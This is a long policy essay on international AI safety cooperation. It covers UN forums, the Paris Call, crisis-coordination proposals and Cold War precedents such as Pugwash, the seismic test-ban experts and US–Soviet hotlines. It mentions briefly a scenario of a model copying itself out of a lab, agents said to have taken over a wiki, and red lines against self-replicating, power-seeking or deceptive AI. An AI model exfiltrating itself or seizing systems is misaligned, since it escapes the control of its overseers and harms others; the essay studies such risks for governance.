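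Some members also work in pairs. Japan's and South Korea's institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 people, according to a Japanese news report by Akinai (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. The researchers and engineers who spent those two days comparing methods will know whom to ask when a test gives a strange result.

### The UN forums and the Paris Call

The UN's new forums include almost everyone, but one of them has a very short mandate. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, open to all 193 member states as well as companies, researchers and civil society. It will meet again in New York in May 2027. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly has so far authorised only that one further session. The Independent International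 Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and presented its first report in Geneva, has a three-year mandate.

The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. That may help the panel last, since governments that disagree about policy can still accept its findings. The dialogue has a harder task. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked building countries' capacity to use AI first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser and took part at working level. Participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise found the meeting useful but abstract, and one thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

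China is building a permanent organisation of its own. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. No Western country signed, and a permanent body does not bring rivals together if only one side joins. Participants in the same discussion saw the signing more as optics than as a source of clear commitments.

The most recent attempt to bring governments and labs together is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which came from a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The parties committed to "a structured framework for cooperation", starting with common ways to evaluate frontier models. They described the institutes' network as a body that could make results more comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create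 a public repository.

The signatories were more cautious about a channel for emergencies. The full text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential. But the parties did not agree to a standing arrangement to run them. They recognised only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and set no date for doing so. Policymakers did promise secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would let a lab's employees raise a concern even if the lab did not want to disclose it.

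The list of signatories varies by source. The Dutch government names nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA reasonably complained that the call lacked enforcement power. Still, the call shows that several leading labs and governments accept in principle that they should warn each other.

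### Agreeing on a response beforehand

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why a warning might not be enough. The leading labs' safety policies specify when a lab must strengthen its safeguards or hold back a model, but they give much less detail on what labs, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments should do together once something has gone wrong. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap and argues that, in a crisis, the parties will have the most important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions.

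Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits from preparation, but the burden falls on whoever prepares. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their options with regulators and competitors. Mengesha points to experiments on climate change in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when players did not know exactly where the danger began, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers also don't know where their thresholds are.

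His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would maintain. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a lab but can't improve itself further. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps. For instance, it could discover before an incident that two companies were each relying on the other to shut off an agent's access.

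Good plans might earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act when its declared trigger was met. That would make a plan a costly signal in Kydd's sense.

A minimal version of the registry would need only scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. It could begin within one country or between two, which seems sensible given how few institutions include both Washington and Beijing. Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to follow, and that filing could create false confidence. Nobody has tried the registry, so its benefits are still speculative. But plans go out of date and people need to rehearse them, so a permanent body could do work that a summit can't.

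Cyrus Hodes, AI Safety Connect's co-founder, uses a recent incident to make a more urgent case. In December 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how differently governments responded. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the offices of X, Musk's social network. India demanded compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor set a five-day deadline, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents. xAI then blocked such images only in places where they were illegal.

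Hodes argues that governments had the will to act but lacked the infrastructure to act together. He wants a standing rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, with a binding duty to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. Governments would also sign notification agreements that require their counterparts to respond within their own legal powers. He would build this on the existing network of institutes, which would have to take on a very different job and find a way to work with China.

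The Grok case is weaker evidence for channels than it looks. Everyone could see what Grok was doing, and major jurisdictions responded within days, so regulators would have learned little from a faster exchange of information. Their problem was that each had authority only within its own borders, and xAI could comply with the law country by country. Common rules would have helped more. The duty to respond that Hodes proposes is already closer to a law than to a relationship, and he accepts that the long-term answer is treaties that create shared powers of enforcement.

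His network would probably be more useful for incidents that only one party knows about. When OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, the company kept quiet for weeks. A duty to notify within 48 hours would have changed that if it had applied to the lab as well as to governments.

### Bodies that outlive their usefulness

Defenders of summits can fairly reply that summits created most of these standing bodies. An institute can't give itself a mandate or a budget, and the network's founders traced it to the Seoul statement. The network also seems to benefit from the deadlines that summits and other meetings set, and its work might well have taken longer without them. It announced its first joint test at its launch and published the second on the day the Paris summit opened. The third accompanied a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the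 third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and its best-practice guide came out alongside the gathering in Seoul.

Permanence does not guarantee activity, either. The Conference on Disarmament, a permanent forum in Geneva, still meets but has not negotiated a treaty since its work on the nuclear test ban in the 1990s. Members can also stop talking, as China did when it suspended some of its military talks with the United States in 2022. Mengesha warns that a monitoring system without continuous investment will decay into "periodic check-ins" that provide neither early warning nor useful intelligence. Companies and governments would then have even less reason to pay for it.

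Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, and four cities are competing to host it. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) thinks the location matters far less than the institute's mandate, its relations with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. If nobody has to act on such a finding, the institute could do excellent work for years without making much difference.

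## What did scientists from rival states achieve by meeting for years?

American and Soviet scientists kept meeting throughout the Cold War, sometimes when their governments were barely talking. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists together as private individuals to discuss arms control. From 1976 an official group of seismologists worked out how countries could detect each other's nuclear tests. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated to protect nuclear material from theft. The seismologists achieved the clearest result of the three, though Pugwash is the most famous.

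### How Pugwash worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was far larger than its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, and one of the crew died. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed a manifesto urging their colleagues around the world to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries, four of them Soviet, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate with an estate there, paid for the meeting.

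Pugwash's rules resembled those of a closed AI workshop today. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how scientists came by invitation, spoke for themselves and not their governments, and talked in private before publishing a statement of their findings. But Pugwash also had a permanent committee, at first three Britons, an American and a Soviet physicist. It met two or three times a year, chose the topics and participants, and sent a newsletter to heads of state. The physicist Joseph Rotblat ran the secretariat from 1957 to 1973. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020).

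Pugwash was constantly short of money. Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences, but he was friendly with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and many Americans saw him as pro-Soviet. Pugwash broke with him to protect its reputation for neutrality, then struggled to replace him. The American branch thought it needed $50,000 for 1963, roughly $400,000 in 2019 prices, and in most years had to manage on about half that, according to a study summarised in Karnofsky (2019), *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

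Pugwash was also not fully independent of governments. Communist countries sent official delegations, and the Soviet government tried, with mixed success, to direct what its scientists said. One Soviet participant worked for the KGB. The Western organisers liked to include scientists with government connections. Critics in the West called the participants naive, or worse, but ideas could reach people in power through these connections.

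### Black boxes and the 1963 test ban

The best-documented example began at the tenth conference, in London in September 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and could not agree about underground ones. Washington wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and Moscow suspected that inspectors would be spies. Two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, suggested automatic seismic stations that would need no foreign staff. These became known as "black boxes", and both the American and the Soviet participants liked them. (Rethinking Security (2025), a British peace and security network, credits the idea to American and Russian scientists at the conference.)

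Three weeks later, Khrushchev (1962) accepted the idea in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* and offered to allow two or three such stations on the territory of each nuclear power. John F. Kennedy brought up Pugwash with his advisers the next day, in a White House recording transcribed in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. He called the suggestions interesting in his reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. But his scientists wanted far more than two or three stations, and he still wanted some inspections because the stations would leave the cause of some tremors in doubt.

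An idea from a private meeting had, impressively, reached both leaders within a month, but it did not settle the argument. By March 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections a year and Moscow would allow only three, as The Harvard Crimson reported. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind for which anyone had proposed black boxes. Khrushchev had already noted in his letter that the two sides no longer disagreed about how to monitor the other three kinds.

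Even so, people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash with helping to bring about the treaty, according to Karnofsky's summary. They may have been thinking of the years of discussion about fallout, or simply the habit of talking. The treaty also had many other causes. The National Security Archive lists world opinion, pressure from allies and fear that more countries would get the bomb among the concerns behind the American position. Khrushchev wrote in December 1962 that the end of the Cuban missile crisis had made a test ban possible. Pugwash was also not the only unofficial channel, since Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, twice went to see Khrushchev as Kennedy's emissary (Pietrobon 2016).

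It seems likely that Pugwash made a complete ban look more achievable, and much less certain that it changed the treaty the governments signed.

### Did Pugwash change Moscow's mind about missile defence?

Rethinking Security lists several later agreements that Pugwash often gets credit for, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers have most closely studied the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles.

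American scientists had come to think that missile defences were dangerous because if one side built them, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. They also thought a country with defences would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because it would then have to stop only the missiles the enemy had left. The Americans took these arguments to their Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it.

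Rani, in a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the evidence that these talks made a difference, much of it from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964, but he was more sympathetic later that year, after more informal talks. Soviet participants or their superiors in the scientific establishment had access to the top leadership, and the Soviet government eventually used the same argument in public. The conversations probably would not have happened without Pugwash, because when it began the two sides' scientists had almost no other way to discuss such things.

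The least certain step is whether the scientists' argument influenced Soviet leaders. Very little evidence survives of what the leaders heard from their advisers. They could also have heard the argument from American officials, and they had other reasons to want an arms control agreement. They may even have decided that missile defences would never work, in which case giving them up was no sacrifice. Rani considers it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and that the leaders would have signed anyway.

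Even a 50% chance that the talks made the difference would be a very good return on such small budgets, since the treaty lasted thirty years. But it would be a mistake to expect as much from a typical dialogue, because Rani chose this case as a plausible big success. A commenter on the study pointed out the risk of picking cases by their outcome, and Rani replied that the aim was to see how much such talks can achieve at their best.

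Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. He may have overstated their influence, as politicians often do when they thank peace campaigners, but one of the advisers he had in mind, Yevgeny Velikhov, had attended the conferences.

### Seismologists without a treaty

Telling a distant underground explosion from an earthquake usually takes several seismic stations. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from blocks of rock slipping past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. Seismologists can work out where the event happened and roughly how deep it was by comparing when the waves reach different stations. Signals from small explosions fade with distance, so a country checking on a rival needs recordings from stations near the rival's test sites. A ban on underground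 tests would therefore depend on countries sharing their data.

Experts from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed that a monitoring system was feasible. They had to extrapolate from a single small American explosion, and others soon disputed the details. Another expert meeting followed in 1973. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, it convinced two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, that ad hoc meetings would never produce anything concrete and that a group of experts should work continuously under a political mandate. Sweden proposed such a group to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976.

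The conference gave the group long mandates and a formal link to governments, and let the scientists choose their own leaders and manage their own work. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) recorded the group's 32nd session in the summer of 1991, so it had met about twice a year, as often as AI Safety Connect plans to meet. But the seismologists did most of their work between sessions at their home institutes, which contributed staff, stations and money.

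The scientists first designed a system on paper, in reports published in 1978 and 1979. In 1984 they ran the first worldwide trial, in which countries mainly exchanged simple measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. Governments found this easier to accept than handing over the recordings themselves, but without the recordings, others could not redo the analysis. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging recordings as well, and countries did so in the second trial, in 1991. The group then revised its design to use a single international data centre and a network of high-quality stations chosen for the purpose, which it tested at full scale from 1995.

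For most of this time the system had no treaty to monitor. The conference did not begin negotiating one until 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. The treaty provides for four kinds of monitoring: seismic stations, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-pitched sound in the air, and samplers for radioactive particles. Ringdal (1996) wrote during the negotiations that the seismic part was the most developed of the four, largely because of the group's work. The other three networks followed its model. NORSAR (2025), the Norwegian institute that runs six of the stations, gives the total across all four networks as about 300.

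The group's contribution is fairly easy to trace, because the treaty uses the seismic system that the group designed and tested. The end of the Cold War had much more to do with bringing about the treaty itself, but when governments finally wanted a ban, they already had a tested way of checking it. In terms of the inspection game described earlier, the seismologists had spent twenty years raising q, the chance of catching a cheat, before governments agreed to the ban.

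The stations still operate, but the political result is less secure. The treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by a list of countries that includes the United States and China, neither of which has ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

### Weapons scientists and loose nuclear material

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind hundreds of tonnes of uranium and plutonium that could be made into bombs. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, armed guards and fear of the state more than on measuring the material, and staff at many sites did not know exactly how much they had. The guards and scientists were now going months without pay.

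In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two main weapons design laboratories visited their American counterparts at Los Alamos and Livermore, and the Americans soon returned the visit. Some of the scientists had already met in 1988, when American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of such explosions. The laboratories started with basic physics, such as joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields, which interested both sides and gave away few secrets.

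The US government already had a programme to help secure Russian nuclear material, but progress was slow, partly because Russian officials did not want Americans inside sensitive sites. In 1994 the US Department of Energy let its laboratories contract directly with Russian institutes. The initial budget was a few million dollars, much of which paid Russian specialists to design and install their own equipment, such as radiation detectors at the gates, tamper-evident seals and computerised inventories. The first demonstration, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, was ready by the end of that year, and within a few years the work had spread to dozens of sites.

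Success made the programme larger and more official. In the late 1990s, the Department of Energy merged the laboratories' work with the government programme. American auditors wanted to see what American money had bought, but Russian security officials objected. The main agreement behind American help expired in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea the following year, the US government restricted contacts between the laboratories, and in December 2014 Russia said it would stop accepting help with security at most of its nuclear sites. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement on joint nuclear research.

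The scientists had worked together for more than twenty years, but they could not prevent this. Their relationships had helped get Americans into places that diplomats could not, but a government could always take away access to a weapons site. A similar, smaller programme between American and Chinese weapons laboratories began in 1994 and ended within about five years, after Americans accused China of stealing nuclear secrets.

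The laboratories left behind detectors, inventories and people who know how to use them. It is harder to say how many thefts this work prevented. Known cases of stolen Russian material became rarer after the mid-1990s, but Russia had also started paying its guards again, which may explain some of the decline.

### What helped, and why it is hard to prove

In each case, scientists did best when they worked on a narrow technical problem. Physicists from rival countries can agree on whether a detector works even when they disagree about politics. Pugwash started out discussing how to end war, but the best evidence of its influence concerns seismic stations and missile defence.

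The same people also stayed involved for a long time. Rotblat ran Pugwash's affairs for sixteen years. Svein Mykkeltveit, a Norwegian seismologist, joined the Group of Scientific Experts in 1986, helped to plan its third trial, and was still leading work on verification for the treaty's organisation in 2019, according to NORSAR. People with that much experience know which colleagues exaggerate and which ones their governments listen to. On missile defence, it took repeated conversations to win over sceptical Soviet scientists.

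The scientists also needed to get their work to people who could use it. The seismologists reported to a negotiating forum, the weapons laboratories belonged to their governments, and Pugwash relied on its members' contacts at home. Pugwash's route was the least dependable and the hardest for historians to trace, because a scientist's private conversation with a minister may leave no record. Kraft and colleagues add that many of the relevant documents are still secret.

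A deeper problem with proving cause is that governments allow scientific meetings and sign treaties when relations are improving, so the two could go together even if the meetings did nothing. Kraft and colleagues list the thaw after Stalin's death among the conditions that made Pugwash possible. The Group of Scientific Experts is stronger evidence, partly because it kept working through the early 1980s, when relations were dreadful. It could do so because governments only had to share data from stations on their own territory, not let foreigners into weapons laboratories.

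### The AI dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the nearest thing to an AI Pugwash, and Gardels compares the two in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. He is not a neutral observer, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third meeting. The dialogues bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize: Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

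In Beijing in 2024 the group agreed on red lines. Nobody should develop AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice later that year, it made three recommendations:

- States should create an international body to bring their AI safety authorities together and prepare for emergencies.
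- Developers should have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the red lines.
- Independent funds should pay for research on safety and verification, and should eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

These proposals are sensible, but very broad compared with a sealed box of instruments. No government has come close to the funding target. The institutes' network does some of the work proposed for the international body, but without China. The idea of red lines has spread further, and AI Safety Connect put it on the agenda of its 2025 workshop for frontier labs. But agreeing that red lines should exist is much easier than agreeing on how to tell when a model is about to cross one.

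The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a more specialised dialogue on AI in national security since about 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how teams of security and technology experts met quietly in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, one of AI Safety Connect's funders. By their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they had agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that weapons using AI should be subject to appropriate human oversight and comply with international law.

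They had also started a glossary. The first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". The teams set the two governments' official definitions side by side, rather than trying to write shared ones, so that each government could see what the other meant. This is probably very useful, since an official who misunderstands a word in a crisis may not have time to discover the mistake.

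The two governments opened official talks on AI in 2024, and in November that year their presidents publicly agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have helped, since its participants had said the same thing earlier and, according to Brookings, worked discreetly partly to make official talks easier. But the American government had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022, so the difficult step was getting Beijing to join the statement, and the public record does not show who achieved that. The missile defence case has the same gap in the evidence, but the archives on this agreement will stay closed for decades.

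Shorter contacts can also be worth having. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren spent six days in China in April 2026, about two weeks before Trump and Xi met, discussing the risk that humans lose control of advanced AI (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). One of them presented a method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, for spotting early warning signs. They came back convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue. They announced no joint text or technical project, but it would be unfair to expect one after six days.

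### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has come closest to bringing rival labs as well as rival countries into the same process. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A committee of eight drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* from existing research agendas, and participants revised it over several rounds (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025).

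The text covers only technical research, not policy, in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. It also identifies areas where competitors could help each other with little downside. Boeing and Airbus are rivals but share safety information, because a crash hurts them both. Tegmark and colleagues suggest that AI developers could similarly cooperate on thresholds for unacceptable risk and on some verification methods.

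The second meeting, in May 2026, brought together more than 100 contributors from 13 countries for a new edition. All eight members of the original committee stayed on, and the enlarged committee of 14 includes four scientists who were at the Venice dialogue (Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang). The same people are beginning to return each year, as participants did at Pugwash. In 2025 the contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but nobody from China's largest technology companies. The 2026 contributors also include people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. As at Pugwash, all of them took part as individuals.

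The new edition adds a fourth area of research, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because recent incidents suggest that prevention will not be enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. For example, developers should give an agent only the access it needs, and people should be able to interrupt it. Leading developers contributed their own practices, which makes the companion report more concrete than most international texts on AI.

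However, it does not oblige any of them to follow the principles. Singapore AISI acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If so, the problem is weak incentives and accountability rather than a lack of agreement among scientists. Neither edition contains a commitment from a lab or a government, and it is hard to find a lab or government decision that clearly resulted from either edition.

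AI still lacks an equivalent of the Group of Scientific Experts, in which specialists from both rivals would build and test something together with their governments' backing. The safety institutes' joint tests use a similar method, but China takes no part in them. The Venice group has already identified a suitable task, which is research on how states could check a developer's test results without exposing the developer's secrets. American and Chinese engineers could try out such methods on a harmless model before either government agreed to any limits. They would need to work much faster than the seismologists did, and a government would need to ask for the results.

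## Can rival governments warn each other of AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Rival powers have been building crisis channels for more than sixty years, with mixed results. Washington and Moscow used theirs to exchange messages during several wars, but Beijing has repeatedly failed to answer American calls when the Americans most wanted to talk.

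### A written line between Washington and Moscow

In October 1962, Khrushchev's long letter proposing a way to end the Cuban missile crisis took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. Because the usual diplomatic route was too slow, the Soviet government used the radio two days later to announce that it would remove its missiles. The following June the two countries agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August 1963.

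The hotline was a set of teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent over a wire, rather than a red telephone. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. Using text gave leaders time to consult their advisers before replying and avoided the mistakes interpreters make in live conversation. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour, day and night, often passages from books, so they would quickly notice if the line failed.

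The two governments first made serious use of the line in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 of the crew. Israel said the attack was a mistake. American carriers in the Mediterranean sent aircraft to help the ship. Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was joining the war, so Johnson told Kosygin what the planes were for, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

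Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast and replied that he was pressing Israel to stop. Leaders used the hotline for threats as well as reassurance, which was probably still better than leaving each other to guess.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow did not ensure that the messages sent over it were honest. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the equipment worked perfectly. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter said on television that this was false, and relations got worse.

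A later arrangement is closer to what governments would need for AI incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to report worrying cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged notices of missile launches around the clock. The agreement was meant to let a country explain malicious activity that seemed to come from its territory before the other side took it for an attack. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the channel to warn Moscow not to interfere with the American election. That message was an accusation, and public examples of either country using the channel to admit an accident are hard to find.

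### Rules for ships, and a meeting every year

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 was for naval officers rather than presidents, and was meant to prevent crises. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other in the 1960s, and their captains sometimes held a collision course to make the other ship turn away. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea and crashed, killing its whole crew.

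The agreement laid down practical rules:

- Ships had to keep clear of each other, and a ship watching another could not get in its way.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them.
- Each navy had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

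The negotiators did not set a minimum distance between ships, so captains had to use their judgement. When something went wrong, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. Once a year, a delegation from one navy visited the other to review the year's cases. The meetings were between professionals and received little publicity, and the officers could admit that a captain had been reckless without their governments conceding anything about the Cold War.

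Incident counts depend on what a navy calls an incident, but the people involved thought the agreement worked. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary and a hawk on the Soviet Union, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the fall, but relations were terrible again by the early 1980s. The annual reviews continued even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and, in 1983, shot down a Korean airliner.

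The agreement was much less useful when the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The American government thought its ships had a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters there, and the Soviet government disagreed. The agreement couldn't settle that dispute because it was a code for safe seamanship.

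### When Beijing did not answer

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had been aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency and had the wrong location. A direct telephone line had linked the American and Chinese presidents since the previous year. But Lim and Kok, discussing the new AI channel, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for a week.

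On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador to China, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had got to know senior Chinese officers while commanding American forces in the Pacific. Advocates of lasting channels would want someone like him in the job, but for hours he could not get anyone in authority to take his calls. He later negotiated the letter of regret that led to the release of the 24 crew members after eleven days, and his contacts may have helped with that.

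The two countries also had a standing arrangement for accidents at sea and in the air, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which their defence ministers had signed in January 1998. It provided for annual meetings and working groups, but it was not an emergency line and, unlike the American–Soviet agreement, contained no rules of conduct. Officials held a special meeting under it in Guam in September 2001, more than five months after the collision. The two militaries did not agree on detailed rules for encounters between their ships until 2014. They added rules for aircraft in 2015, and both sets are non-binding.

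Both governments have restricted military contact in response to disputes. The Pentagon cut back exchanges after the 2001 collision. China suspended military contacts over American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2022 it cancelled the maritime consultations and other talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The next February the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, and the maritime meetings resumed in Hawaii the following April.

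Chinese generals do sometimes answer calls from their American counterparts. In October 2020 Mark Milley, America's most senior officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, after seeing intelligence suggesting that the Chinese feared an American attack. Milley told him that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

### Why some lines went silent

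Part of the explanation is that a Chinese officer or diplomat takes a large personal risk by speaking before the top leadership has settled on a position. In the first hours after a collision, he may have nothing he is allowed to say. More phone lines to the same officials would not fix that. A narrow script agreed beforehand might, if it let a duty officer confirm basic facts without discussing blame.

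China and the United States also wanted different things from their maritime arrangement. The American and Soviet navies both sailed all over the world and wanted to do so safely, but American ships and planes patrol close to China's coast far more than Chinese ones patrol close to America's. A common Chinese objection is that rules for safe encounters make it easier for the Americans to stay. If Beijing wants the patrols to stop, it has some reason to let them keep feeling dangerous.

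Blame seems to matter most. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* and Milley's calls explained what American forces were or weren't about to do, and the recipients had good reason to want to know. In 1999 and 2001, Chinese citizens were already dead and the public was furious. Taking the call might have looked like accepting an excuse, and refusing it was a way to show anger. These are only a few cases, and China has changed since 1999, but they suggest that a warning has a much better chance of being accepted if it arrives before the other side has suffered losses.

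AI looks more like the Cold War at sea than the waters off Hainan, because each country's AI agents can accidentally intrude on the other's systems. But AI incidents look harder to detect. When two ships collide, both navies know it, whereas neither government may notice when an AI agent intrudes on the other country's systems.

### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to them the previous November. The American officials came from the White House and the State Department. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from several other ministries. The Americans described the talks as candid and constructive and said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's access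 to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks then moved into trade channels. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system on 20 September at a meeting with He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy. China's commerce ministry called that round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism" and said follow-up would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

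Trump did not sound eager for much more. On the day of his summit with Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported. The two governments still published an agreement when the visit ended.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an agreement between the two countries to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this alongside the American version, which is almost the same but calls AI "super intelligence" or SI, Trump's preferred name for it. The two governments have differed more in their other statements about the agreement.

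| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Agenda | Risks and benefits; Bessent later added testing before release and human control | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Global rules | Dialogue must not drift towards global governance | The UN should be the main channel |

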